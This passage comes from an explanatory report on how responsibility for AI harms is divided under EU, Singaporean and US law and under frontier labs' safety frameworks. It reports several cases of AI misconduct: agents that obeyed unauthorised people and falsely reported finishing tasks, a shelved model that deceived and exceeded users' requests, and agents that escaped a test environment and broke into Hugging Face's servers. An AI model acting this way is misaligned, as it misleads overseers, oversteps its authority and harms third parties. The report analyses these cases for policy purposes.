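The American supplier has none of these roles for the hiring tool, but it must have a written agreement with the Canadian provider on the information, technical access and other help it will supply. Separate rules cover general-purpose models like the American one, and an EU code of practice adds detail for the largest.

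Suppose the tool has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down applicants with career gaps, many of whom are women who took time off to have children. The provider has the best chance of finding this bias before the sale, but for hiring tools the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance without an outside assessor. The importer and distributor mainly check paperwork, so a biased tool with complete documents would probably get past both.

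The supermarket is the first company to see how the tool treats real applicants. *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, lists monitoring the system as one of the deployer's duties, along with suspending its use and informing others if a risk appears.

*Article 26*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. An outside applicant is not yet a worker, but another paragraph of the article, which Blue Note Logic quotes, requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them. Without this notice, a rejected applicant would have little reason to suspect the ranking.

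### When the employer becomes the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, lists three ways in which another company can take over the provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
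- It changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

The supermarket could do the last of these almost by accident. If its personnel department sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, the supermarket may become the provider of a hiring tool. It would then need technical documentation and a risk management system for a model it did not build.

Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that the original provider must help by supplying enough documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. These requirements address the kind of failure that left Boeing's technical pilots unaware of the change to MCAS.

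But the original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot supplier could add one sentence to its terms, and the supermarket would then have the provider's duties without the information. The supermarket might still rely on the separate requirement for a written agreement with suppliers, though it would have little power to negotiate with a large AI company. The Commission's AI Office can publish model contract terms, but using them is voluntary.

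*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes real supply chains as often far more complex and changeable than the Act's roles. In the hiring example, the American supplier might update its model every month. Each update could change the ranking of applicants even if the Canadian provider and the supermarket changed nothing.

### Written responsibilities inside the provider

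Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system that includes a written accountability framework. The framework must set out what managers and other staff are responsible for in design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring, incident reports, record-keeping and other areas.

This rule comes closer to the York group's proposal than any other in the Act. The Canadian company would have to decide which team checks the training data for bias. But the Act does not require the framework to name individuals, state their potential liability or trace how one team's failure would affect another, so an ordinary RACI chart might be enough. The rule also applies only to providers, so the supermarket does not need a similar document for its own managers.

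The European Union has also extended a simplified form of quality management from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. This saves them money, but many AI developers are small firms, where one person may both build a system and approve it.

Providers must still monitor their systems after selling them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the Commission has to publish guidance on this monitoring, including a template, by 2 September 2027. That is only three months before the rules start to apply to hiring tools.

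### What human overseers need

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that provides an AI system and the company that deploys it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

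This division would have been useful in Tempe. The safety driver was trained and had the authority to brake, but Uber's software did not alert her while it held back emergency braking. Under rules like these, Uber would have been accountable for that design as the provider and for its poor supervision of drivers as the deployer.

The supermarket's recruiter may have the authority to override the tool but not the time. If 400 people apply and she spends two minutes on each application, reading them all takes more than 13 hours. With only an hour, she will probably read the 30 that the tool ranks highest. She can override the ranking of those 30, but she won't see the applicants ranked below them.

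The Act does not specify how much time an overseer needs, although "necessary support" could reasonably include enough time. The employer must provide this support, so the recruiter is better protected than the nominee under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, who must prove her own diligence. A dated request for more time would help the recruiter show that the employer failed to support her.

The EU has weakened the Act's more general rule on training. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

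### Who pays for the harm

Authorities can fine companies for breaking the AI Act, but the Act gives injured people no right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, gives them that right for certain kinds of harm. It makes clear that software is a product, even when a company supplies it without hardware. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date.

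Suppose the hospital with the linen trolley is in the Netherlands and buys the trolley in 2027. The visitor with the broken ankle would have to prove that the trolley was defective and that the defect caused his injury. Liability is strict, so he would not have to prove carelessness. If several companies were liable, he could claim the full amount from any of them.

The directive also makes evidence easier to obtain. Once the visitor presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records, with some protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the trolley was defective. The visitor's lawyer could therefore obtain the test log with its blank entry for the dim-light test.

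For very complex products, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. This could help a patient harmed by an opaque tool like York's diabetes predictor.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The trolley's manufacturer could not use it, because one ordinary test would have exposed the fault.

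The directive would not help the applicant whom the hiring tool marked down, because it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not discrimination by itself. She would probably sue the supermarket under equality law. If she presents facts that suggest sex discrimination, the supermarket has to prove that it did not discriminate unlawfully. The supermarket might then recover money from the provider, but only if their contract or national law allows it.

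The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company was at fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the AI to produce a harmful output or fail to produce an output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Fault-based claims therefore still depend largely on the law of each member state.

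Neither the AI Act nor the Product Liability Directive makes an employed engineer personally liable for her employer's product, but she can still face a negligence claim or prosecution under national law. If the trolley's manufacturer is Dutch, it can normally recover compensation from her only if she caused the harm intentionally or through deliberate recklessness.

Her records therefore do little to protect the company from strict liability, but they could protect her in a disciplinary or criminal case. EU law makes these records more important, because Article 17 of the AI Act requires AI providers to write down what their staff are responsible for, and the Product Liability Directive helps an injured person's lawyer obtain the documents. The AI Act also extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report violations of the Act, which would help an engineer whose manager ignored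 her warning.

### A duty to warn without a duty to repair

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) argue in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* that liability law concentrates too much on finding one responsible party. They point out that developers and users often shape an AI system together, for example when it learns from the people who use it. They want the law to recognise the overlapping responsibilities that result.

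Custers and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that swerves to avoid a passenger aircraft, crashes and injures a person on the ground. The drone did what its maker intended, and its operator could not control the manoeuvre, so the victim might find nobody liable under ordinary rules. Custers and colleagues would consider not only fault but also who could have prevented the injury and who benefits from the drone. The manufacturer and operator would then each pay according to how much control they had.

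The most useful part of the proposal separates identifying a risk from responding to it. An engineer who notices a danger may lack the power or skill to remove it, but she can still warn someone who has them, and her duty would end there. At Boeing, this would have required the engineers who changed MCAS to tell the technical pilots, and Forkner to tell the FAA's training group, whether or not any of them had the authority to redesign the software.

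This would fill the gap in the York guidewords about passing on information. It would also give an engineer a manageable way to show diligence, because a dated warning to the right person would prove she had done her part. The recipient would then be answerable for what happened next.

The rest of the proposal is harsher. Custers and colleagues would presume everyone involved liable unless they could prove they had no control at all. An engineer who wrote any of the code could hardly prove that, however careful she had been. The paper's abstract gives a different test, under which people escape liability by proving they owed no duty of care. The difference could decide many cases, though taking care is not in itself a defence under either test. Custers and colleagues would also impose fiduciary duties, the demanding obligations of loyalty and care that a lawyer owes a client.

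They acknowledge four disadvantages:

- **Wider liability.** Companies may resent the additional burden, although sharing liability could also reduce what each of them pays.
- **Less innovation and cooperation.** Companies may avoid working together, or avoid learning about risks so that they can later deny having had any control.
- **Disputes over shares.** Courts would have to work out fair proportions case by case.
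- **Remaining gaps.** Some systems may behave in ways that nobody could predict or control.

The incentive to remain ignorant is especially serious because it discourages people from looking for problems they would have to report. Custers and colleagues suggest compulsory training and clear policies as a remedy, but GM's training taught staff to avoid the word "defect".

Proportional shares could also leave victims worse off than the Product Liability Directive does. If ten companies each owe a tenth, the victim may have to pursue all ten and lose the share of any that is bankrupt. Custers and colleagues recognise the cost of suing so many parties and want procedural law to address it. They also cited the proposed AI Liability Directive as a sign that the EU was moving towards their approach, but the proposal has since been withdrawn, which weakens that argument.

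### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Roles become harder to separate when an AI system acts as an agent, carrying out a series of steps with little supervision. Besides ranking applicants, the supermarket's software might write to them, check their references and book interviews. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts and control of their own computers. Some obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some reported finishing tasks they had not completed.

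Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary. It recommends limiting an agent's risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls and helping users to act responsibly. Inside a company that deploys agents, it divides the work between four groups:

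| Group | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Senior decision-makers | Set the goals, decide which work agents may do, and choose how to govern them |
| Product teams | Define what the agent should do, build in limits, test it and monitor it |
| Cybersecurity team | Set basic protections and test the agent's security |
| Staff who use the agent | Follow the company's policies and complete training |

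This division covers companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, unlike Article 17 of the EU AI Act. Under such a scheme, the supermarket's directors would have to decide whether an agent may reject applicants without a person's approval. The framework recommends human approval for important or irreversible actions. It also recommends checking whether this oversight works, since people who receive too many requests may approve them without reading them.

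Several companies may have helped build the agent. A model developer supplies the language model, other companies supply tools such as a calendar or a reference-checking service, and the deployer puts the agent into use. The framework recommends that the deployer use contracts to settle who is responsible for matters such as security, performance and data protection. Users need enough information to understand what the agent can do, and employees who work with it also need training.

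This is good preparation, but the supermarket has no legal duty to follow it and faces no penalty under the framework itself if it assigns nobody to a task. The framework also doesn't specify who must compensate an applicant if the model misinterprets her application and the calendar tool then cancels her interview.

### A theorem about the limits of accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that there is no fair way to divide responsibility among the members of some groups of people and AI agents. Their theorem applies when people and agents influence each other in a loop. For example, a hiring agent recommends candidates to a recruiter, then adjusts its next recommendations based on the recruiter's response.

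The theorem assumes that each agent partly follows human intentions and partly acts on its own, and that the loop settles into a stable pattern. It measures an agent's independence by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. "Executive autonomy" is the share of the agent's actions that its human supervisor would not approve. "Epistemic autonomy" is how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's.

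Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions for a fair division of responsibility:

- **Attributability:** only members who helped to cause the outcome bear responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability bound:** a member's share cannot exceed the probability with which that member could have predicted the outcome.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member bears more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

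If *a* is the lowest autonomy score of any agent in the loop, each member can predict certain outcomes of the loop with a probability of at most 1 − *a*. With *n* members, the shares can therefore add up to no more than *n*(1 − *a*). They cannot reach 100% if

*a* > 1 − 1/*n*

For the recruiter and the hiring agent, *n* is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If the agent's executive autonomy is 0.8 and its epistemic autonomy is 0.7, its score is 0.56. Each member can then bear at most 44% of the responsibility, so at least 12% is left unassigned.

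Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three invented cases. A hospital system scores 0.175, well below the threshold of 0.667. A financial trading system scores 0.621, also below the threshold, but a rise to 0.700 would leave 10% of the responsibility unassigned. In a government office, officials review the AI's output but the AI does not adapt to their decisions, so there is no loop and the theorem does not apply. Simulations of 3,000 random systems matched the theorem, but they test whether the mathematics is consistent rather than whether it fits real companies.

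Above the threshold, the theorem rules out any division of responsibility among individual members that meets all four conditions. More audits or oversight boards would not help unless they also reduced the agents' autonomy. The theorem leaves other options open, such as breaking the loop or holding a group collectively responsible.

Singapore's measures fit this model fairly well. Limiting what an agent can do lowers its executive autonomy, and human oversight lowers its epistemic autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the framework has no way to tell when these measures are enough, and that their threshold would provide one. They think the EU AI Act's roles are sound for most systems but may fail for highly autonomous agents in loops with people.

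But the foreseeability condition makes this threshold a poor guide. Suppose the trolley engineer knew that skipping her test created a 1% chance of an injury. Under the theorem's rule, she could bear no more than 1% of the responsibility if the injury happened. If a colleague knew the same and also did nothing, the two could bear 2% between them, and nobody would bear the other 98%. Accountability would fail even without an AI or a loop. Negligence law works differently, since a careless driver can be fully liable for a crash that was unlikely on any given day.

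Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below the threshold by assuming that the members' predictions add up to at least 100%. This assumption does not follow from their definition of foresight, so a score below the threshold does not guarantee that a fair division exists.

The theorem also leaves out the people who matter most to the York group, as Matthias's lift example did. Its proof concerns outcomes that only members of the loop can affect, so it excludes the engineers who trained the hiring agent and the directors who approved its use, even though their decisions shaped how the agent behaves in the loop.

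The agent itself, however, can receive a share, whereas the York group, the EU and Singapore all place responsibility on people or organisations. If the agent's 44% in the hiring example does not count, only the recruiter's 44% remains. If the agent's share is excluded and only one person is in the loop, the theorem's conditions would fail at any level of autonomy above zero.

The paper is still useful in advising that agents should not adapt to a reviewer's responses while the reviewer is deciding. If the hiring agent learns from each of the recruiter's choices, it may repeat her preferences back to her, and her agreement would be little evidence that its ranking is fair. The supermarket could prevent this by having someone examine her choices before the agent learns from them.

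### Records that trace an agent's actions

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose using better records to divide responsibility. An agent may combine components that each passed a safety review but cause harm together. Hu and colleagues want companies to record who built or maintains each component, how the components affected each other, and what each party knew or should have known. Before deployment, each party would also set out its duties and when it can intervene, much as the York group recommends.

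They define a party's contribution to a harm as:

contribution = probability of the harm as events happened − probability of the harm without that party's decisions

A party bears responsibility if it contributed at all to the harm and could reasonably have foreseen it. Unlike Tibebu and Shemtaga, Hu and colleagues do not limit its share to the probability it could have predicted. They assign any remaining responsibility to institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but failed to. The shares then add up to 100%, but it is unclear who bears the remainder if the institutions did their jobs.

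The formula has a serious weakness when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the American model and the Canadian company's scoring rule both mark down career gaps, and either alone would have led to the applicant's rejection. Removing just one would not have changed the outcome, so each has a contribution of zero. Each company could then use the excuse that Thompson rejected, that someone else would have done it anyway. The York group's causal test avoids this problem because each company's decision was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough for the rejection.

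Hu and colleagues tested part of their idea by training monitors, software that watches an agent's steps and estimates whether its task will fail. On four sets of test tasks, the monitors predicted failure much better than chance. In web-browsing tasks, the warning signs included a badly chosen search query, typically a quarter of the way through, and leaving the assigned website for an outside search engine, typically 40% of the way through. Such warnings could let someone stop an agent before it does anything irreversible.

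Predicting failure is much easier than assigning responsibility for it. Hu and colleagues trace the bad query to the developer of the agent's search skill, who had not specified its limits, and the detour to the platform operator, who had not blocked it. They also hold the agent's developer partly responsible for not testing the components together. These judgements are reasonable, but they depend on what each party should have done, which no one can determine from a record of clicks and searches. Hu and colleagues accept that people must make and document such decisions before deployment.

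They also consider the objection that these records would be expensive and favour large companies. They reply that a lack of trust limits the use of agents more than a lack of records does. Better records might well increase trust, but a small developer would still have to pay for them.

How long the records last also matters to the rejected applicant. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. If she learns a year later that the tool rejected many women with career gaps, the log of her application may already have been deleted.

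## Responsibility for safety inside frontier AI companies

If the American supplier's language model in the hiring example is among the most capable, the EU AI Act requires the supplier to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the risk that the model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. A developer can show it meets these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025.

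The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers these risks. The independent experts who drafted it assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the underlying duties was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

### Four assignments in the EU code

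In Commitment 8 of the chapter, companies promise to define who is responsible for systemic risks at every level of the organisation. The code describes four responsibilities and suggests who should hold each in a large company.

| Assignment | Task | Suggested holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risks | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
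| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with managers under them for particular areas |
| Support and monitoring | Assess the risks, and help and check on the people who manage them | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether all this work is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

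Suppose a company is developing a model that might help criminals break into computer networks. The head of research owns this risk, so she has to make sure the model is safe enough or delay it. The chief risk officer's team tests how much the model helps an attacker. An internal auditor checks that the team tested the model at full strength, and reports to the board committee. If nobody ran the test, the chief risk officer has to explain why, and if the head of research refused to provide the computing power for it, she has to explain her refusal.

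The code keeps support and monitoring separate from product work because an executive rewarded for launching models has a reason to accept a flattering assessment of them. Uber's head of operations was in that position before the Tempe crash. The code leaves ownership of the risks with the people who run research and products, since they can change the model. If only a safety executive were responsible, researchers might treat the risks as someone else's concern.

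A company that follows the suggestions is presumed to comply, but it may choose another arrangement. The code assigns responsibility only down to the level of managers, so it does not require a company to name the researcher who runs a particular test. Unlike in British banking, no regulator vets the executives.

Commitment 8 also requires the board and executives to make sure that everyone with an assignment has enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the job. This improves on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which does not guarantee its nominee any of these resources. The amount needed can be large. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for safety monitoring during development at 20%.

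Companies also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code lists possible signs, such as staff who say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and managers who act on internal reports. Another sign is that the company does not dismiss, demote or sue people for giving the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe is true. But these signs are only examples, so a company that retaliated against an employee would not automatically have broken its promise.

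The chapter also commits companies to recording their key decisions about systemic risk. They must keep documents about serious incidents for at least five years, and a description of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model's release. The code says that relevant information is often scattered and may be lost before anyone realises an incident has happened. It also recognises that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which fits a just culture.

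In a statement published with the chapter, the drafters also complained that nobody at the regulator, the Commission's AI Office, had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI and considering what they meant for the office's work.

### The three lines of defence

The four assignments closely resemble the "three lines of defence", a risk management model that banks and auditors have used for decades. The first line is the managers whose work creates a risk and who must control it. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board. In the EU code, these lines correspond to ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The board above them is responsible for oversight.

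The model gives a company several chances to catch a mistake, but it has a poor record in banking. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had given British banks a false sense of security. It found that responsibilities had become blurred and that risk and compliance officers lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money.

TSB showed the same weakness when it went ahead with its migration despite its risk team's warning about testing. An AI company could ignore a well-qualified chief risk officer in the same way, because Commitment 8 does not give the officer the power to stop a release.

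### Who can approve or stop a release

That power depends on each company's own safety framework. Each framework sets capability thresholds and describes the safeguards the company will apply once a model crosses one. California has required the largest developers to publish and follow such frameworks since January 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, assigns a group of senior staff, called the Safety Advisory Group, to recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy and must approve relevant decisions about training and release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on internal governance bodies to judge whether a safety case is adequate.

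The table compares the three companies' 2025 frameworks.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body |
| Who advises or reviews | Safety Advisory Group | Internal and outside experts | Safety councils |
| Who else can stop it | The board | The board | Not specified in the framework |
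| Main records | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Safety case |
| What other employees can do | Raise concerns under a company policy | Report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified in the framework |

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and OpenAI reportedly overhauled its safety controls the following month.

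OpenAI's framework states unusually clearly that the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept residual risk. This makes it harder for the chief executive to claim that safety was a matter for the technical staff. However, the chief executive also has to raise money and beat competitors, so the board's power to reverse these decisions is important.

Anthropic gives a similar responsibility to a named officer. In October 2024 it appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. His expertise was an advantage, but under the arrangement the EU code suggests, an executive in charge of research could not also hold the support and monitoring role, so Anthropic would need someone else for that.

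Google DeepMind's framework is the least specific about individual responsibility. If a council approves an unsafe model, the framework alone does not show which member should have noticed the problem.

None of the three documents assigns tasks to individual researchers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests light tests each time the effective computing power used in training doubles and before new teams get access to the model. A company could easily add the names of the person responsible for each test and the person who reads the results.

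OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to cover legal requirements in California and the EU. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with EU rules and another for complying with California's. It also lists senior staff who can propose changes to the framework, including the head of safety systems and the general counsel. A regulator can use this information to work out which company to contact, but not to identify the person responsible if a test is skipped.

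### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model release over safety concerns. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model.

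Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that a model the company shelved "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was too deceptive, and it went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. It also did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

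OpenAI's cancelled release is some of the better evidence for assigning safety responsibility clearly. Someone was responsible for running the evaluations, the company had a standard for judging the results, and the people in charge accepted the loss of a planned product. At TSB, by contrast, staff dropped an important test and nobody told the board. But the cancellation doesn't prove that the model would have caused harm, and OpenAI might have made the same decision with vaguer roles.

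Jain's explanation covers the model's behaviour but not who made the decision. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate would have decided. A useful record would include that recommendation, who accepted it, and any disagreement within the group. It would also protect the researchers who raised the concerns if a later manager blamed them for the lost revenue.

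### Voluntary standards in American courts

A company's safety promises can matter in court even if no law required them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already affect negligence claims in the United States, because courts consider both what reasonable care would have involved and what companies usually do.

Their main precedent is a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply receivers, but the court still found the tugs at fault because a receiver cost very little compared with the cargo it could save. By this reasoning, an AI developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors were equally careless.

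Kierans and colleagues look to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for the standard of reasonable care. The framework's supplement on generative AI suggests that companies prepare a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system whose risks are unacceptable. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a developer without such a plan would be liable for the resulting damage, and that many developers appeared to be in breach already.

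A court can treat a voluntary framework as evidence of reasonable care, but it does not have to adopt every suggestion in it. If a company lacked a plan that the framework suggests, the claimant would also have to prove that the missing plan caused the harm. The framework itself lets companies apply it as best suits their needs.

The argument has become stronger in one respect, because a developer would now find it harder to call stopping impractical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training on its latest models. The company used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold.

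Kierans and colleagues also argue that good records benefit careful companies. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that documenting governance thoroughly can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. This supports the diligence claim for companies but does little to support it for employed engineers, who seldom pay damages and do not buy the insurance.

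A company's promises can also help its opponents. OpenAI's did after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running on its experimental models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

California sued OpenAI over this on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of an escape and had broken its internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure.

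The claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance rather than negligence, and no court has yet ruled on them. But the case shows how a safety policy can become evidence against the company that wrote it. A cautious lawyer might respond by making the next policy vaguer, and so less useful to the staff who have to follow it.

### Blaming the model

Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that developers' frameworks misplace responsibility by concentrating on whether the model might deceive its developer, undermine safeguards or escape control. When something goes wrong, the model then appears solely responsible.

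Singhal traces a model's behaviour back to four human sources:

- **Training data:** people wrote it, and others chose what to include.
- **Preference rankings:** people compared the model's answers, and developers trained it to give the kind they preferred.
- **Written principles:** some developers write a "constitution" that describes how the model should behave.
- **Thresholds:** developers decide which test results call for stronger safeguards.

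The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because its developer has given the model good judgement. Singhal thinks a model that "goes rogue" has crossed a line that people drew, in a situation they did not foresee. The idea reverses Elish's moral crumple zone, because blaming the machine protects the people and institutions behind it.

Singhal also objects that the frameworks provide security rather than safety. Engineers usually define safety as freedom from intolerable risk, which depends on what society will tolerate and on how the whole system is used. The frameworks mainly test whether a model stays within boundaries its developer chose. A developer can therefore fully comply with its own framework while people use the model in ways that endanger others.

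Commitment 8 assigns responsibility to directors, executives and managers, and OpenAI's framework names the person who accepts the remaining risk, so the charge that these documents treat the model as the sole author is too broad. Singhal acknowledges the objection that frameworks already assign responsibility within the organisation, but replies that the developer still chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards, so the company whose conduct is in question decides what is tolerable.

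The critique is more convincing about incident reports. The EU code requires a report to describe the chain of events, the model's outputs, the inputs it received and any safeguards that failed. It does not expressly require the report to identify who decided to run the test or who approved the safeguards. Singhal and the York group would include that information. Companies might already have it, because the code requires them to keep track of key decisions, but the authorities may have to ask for it.

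California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack takes a similar view. It rejects the account of a "rogue" AI and describes the attack as a foreseeable result of OpenAI's decisions. However, it names no individuals. The defendants are two OpenAI organisations and "Does 1-100", the usual placeholder in California for people or companies the state may identify later.

Tracing responsibility back to every contributor also has limits. Thousands of people may have written or ranked the text that shaped one harmful answer, and each contributed almost nothing, like the clinic staff in the diabetes example. Singhal accepts that responsibility should depend on each person's knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. In practice, that would lead investigators to the people who chose the data, wrote the ranking instructions and approved the tests.

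### The dismissal of three safety staff at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In a letter on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reports that OpenAI might have limited the audit. Representative Casar's office separately complained that the company had not released the agents' logs.

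By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the attack, and the third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. They published a joint letter on 8 October, and OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day.

The table gives their accounts of the reasons, as reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

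| Person | Relevant work | Their account of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | OpenAI said that she had accessed an executive's email. She says it had given her access for recruiting, and that IT had not acted on her request to remove it |
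| Mikita Balesni | Preserving people's ability to monitor AI, together with other companies | OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its short-term interests |

OpenAI gives a different explanation for the dismissals. It said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It told Fortune there was a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not disclosed what information each person allegedly mishandled.

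The letter denies any wrongdoing in the contact with METR. On 1 September, the news site The Information published an article about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. The letter denies that the three people leaked concerns about this to the site. It says Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Some important facts appear undisputed. OpenAI brought in METR, Korbak was METR's technical contact, and OpenAI dismissed all three, citing their handling of sensitive information. The disagreement is about whether they broke OpenAI's rules and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. Nobody outside the company can settle this without seeing the policies, the messages and the investigation's findings.

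Korbak said, "Talking to METR was my job," and OpenAI has not publicly denied it. But being a contact does not in itself authorise someone to share everything, and it does not show which channel he should have used or who had to approve a disclosure. He had a duty to help an independent investigation and a duty to protect confidential information. The York guideword "conflicting" covers this kind of clash, and a team that applied it to his role could have asked in advance who would resolve the conflict.

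A short written protocol could have prevented much of the dispute. It would have listed what METR was entitled to see, named someone who could approve exceptions quickly, and required a log of each disclosure. It should also have let METR appeal to the board if a manager refused access, because otherwise the approver could have quietly limited the investigation. Either Korbak or OpenAI could then have used the log as evidence of whether he had followed the protocol.

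Wang's case shows the practical weakness of the diligence claim. A dated request to remove her access to the email account would be the kind of record that the York group recommends, but it is probably in OpenAI's systems, which she can no longer use. Like Forkner at Boeing, she may need lawyers and a court to obtain evidence that she took care.

The dismissals may also discourage other staff from helping outside evaluators. The letter describes current employees as afraid to speak up and raises the concern that OpenAI will use the case to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors can see. Even if every dismissal was justified, colleagues who don't know the reasons can't tell which conduct to avoid. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty, without revealing anything about the three people, by publishing its rules for contact with evaluators.

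### Whom whistleblower laws protect

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and protects some of their employees. As Singhal points out, it creates no new liability for harm that AI causes.

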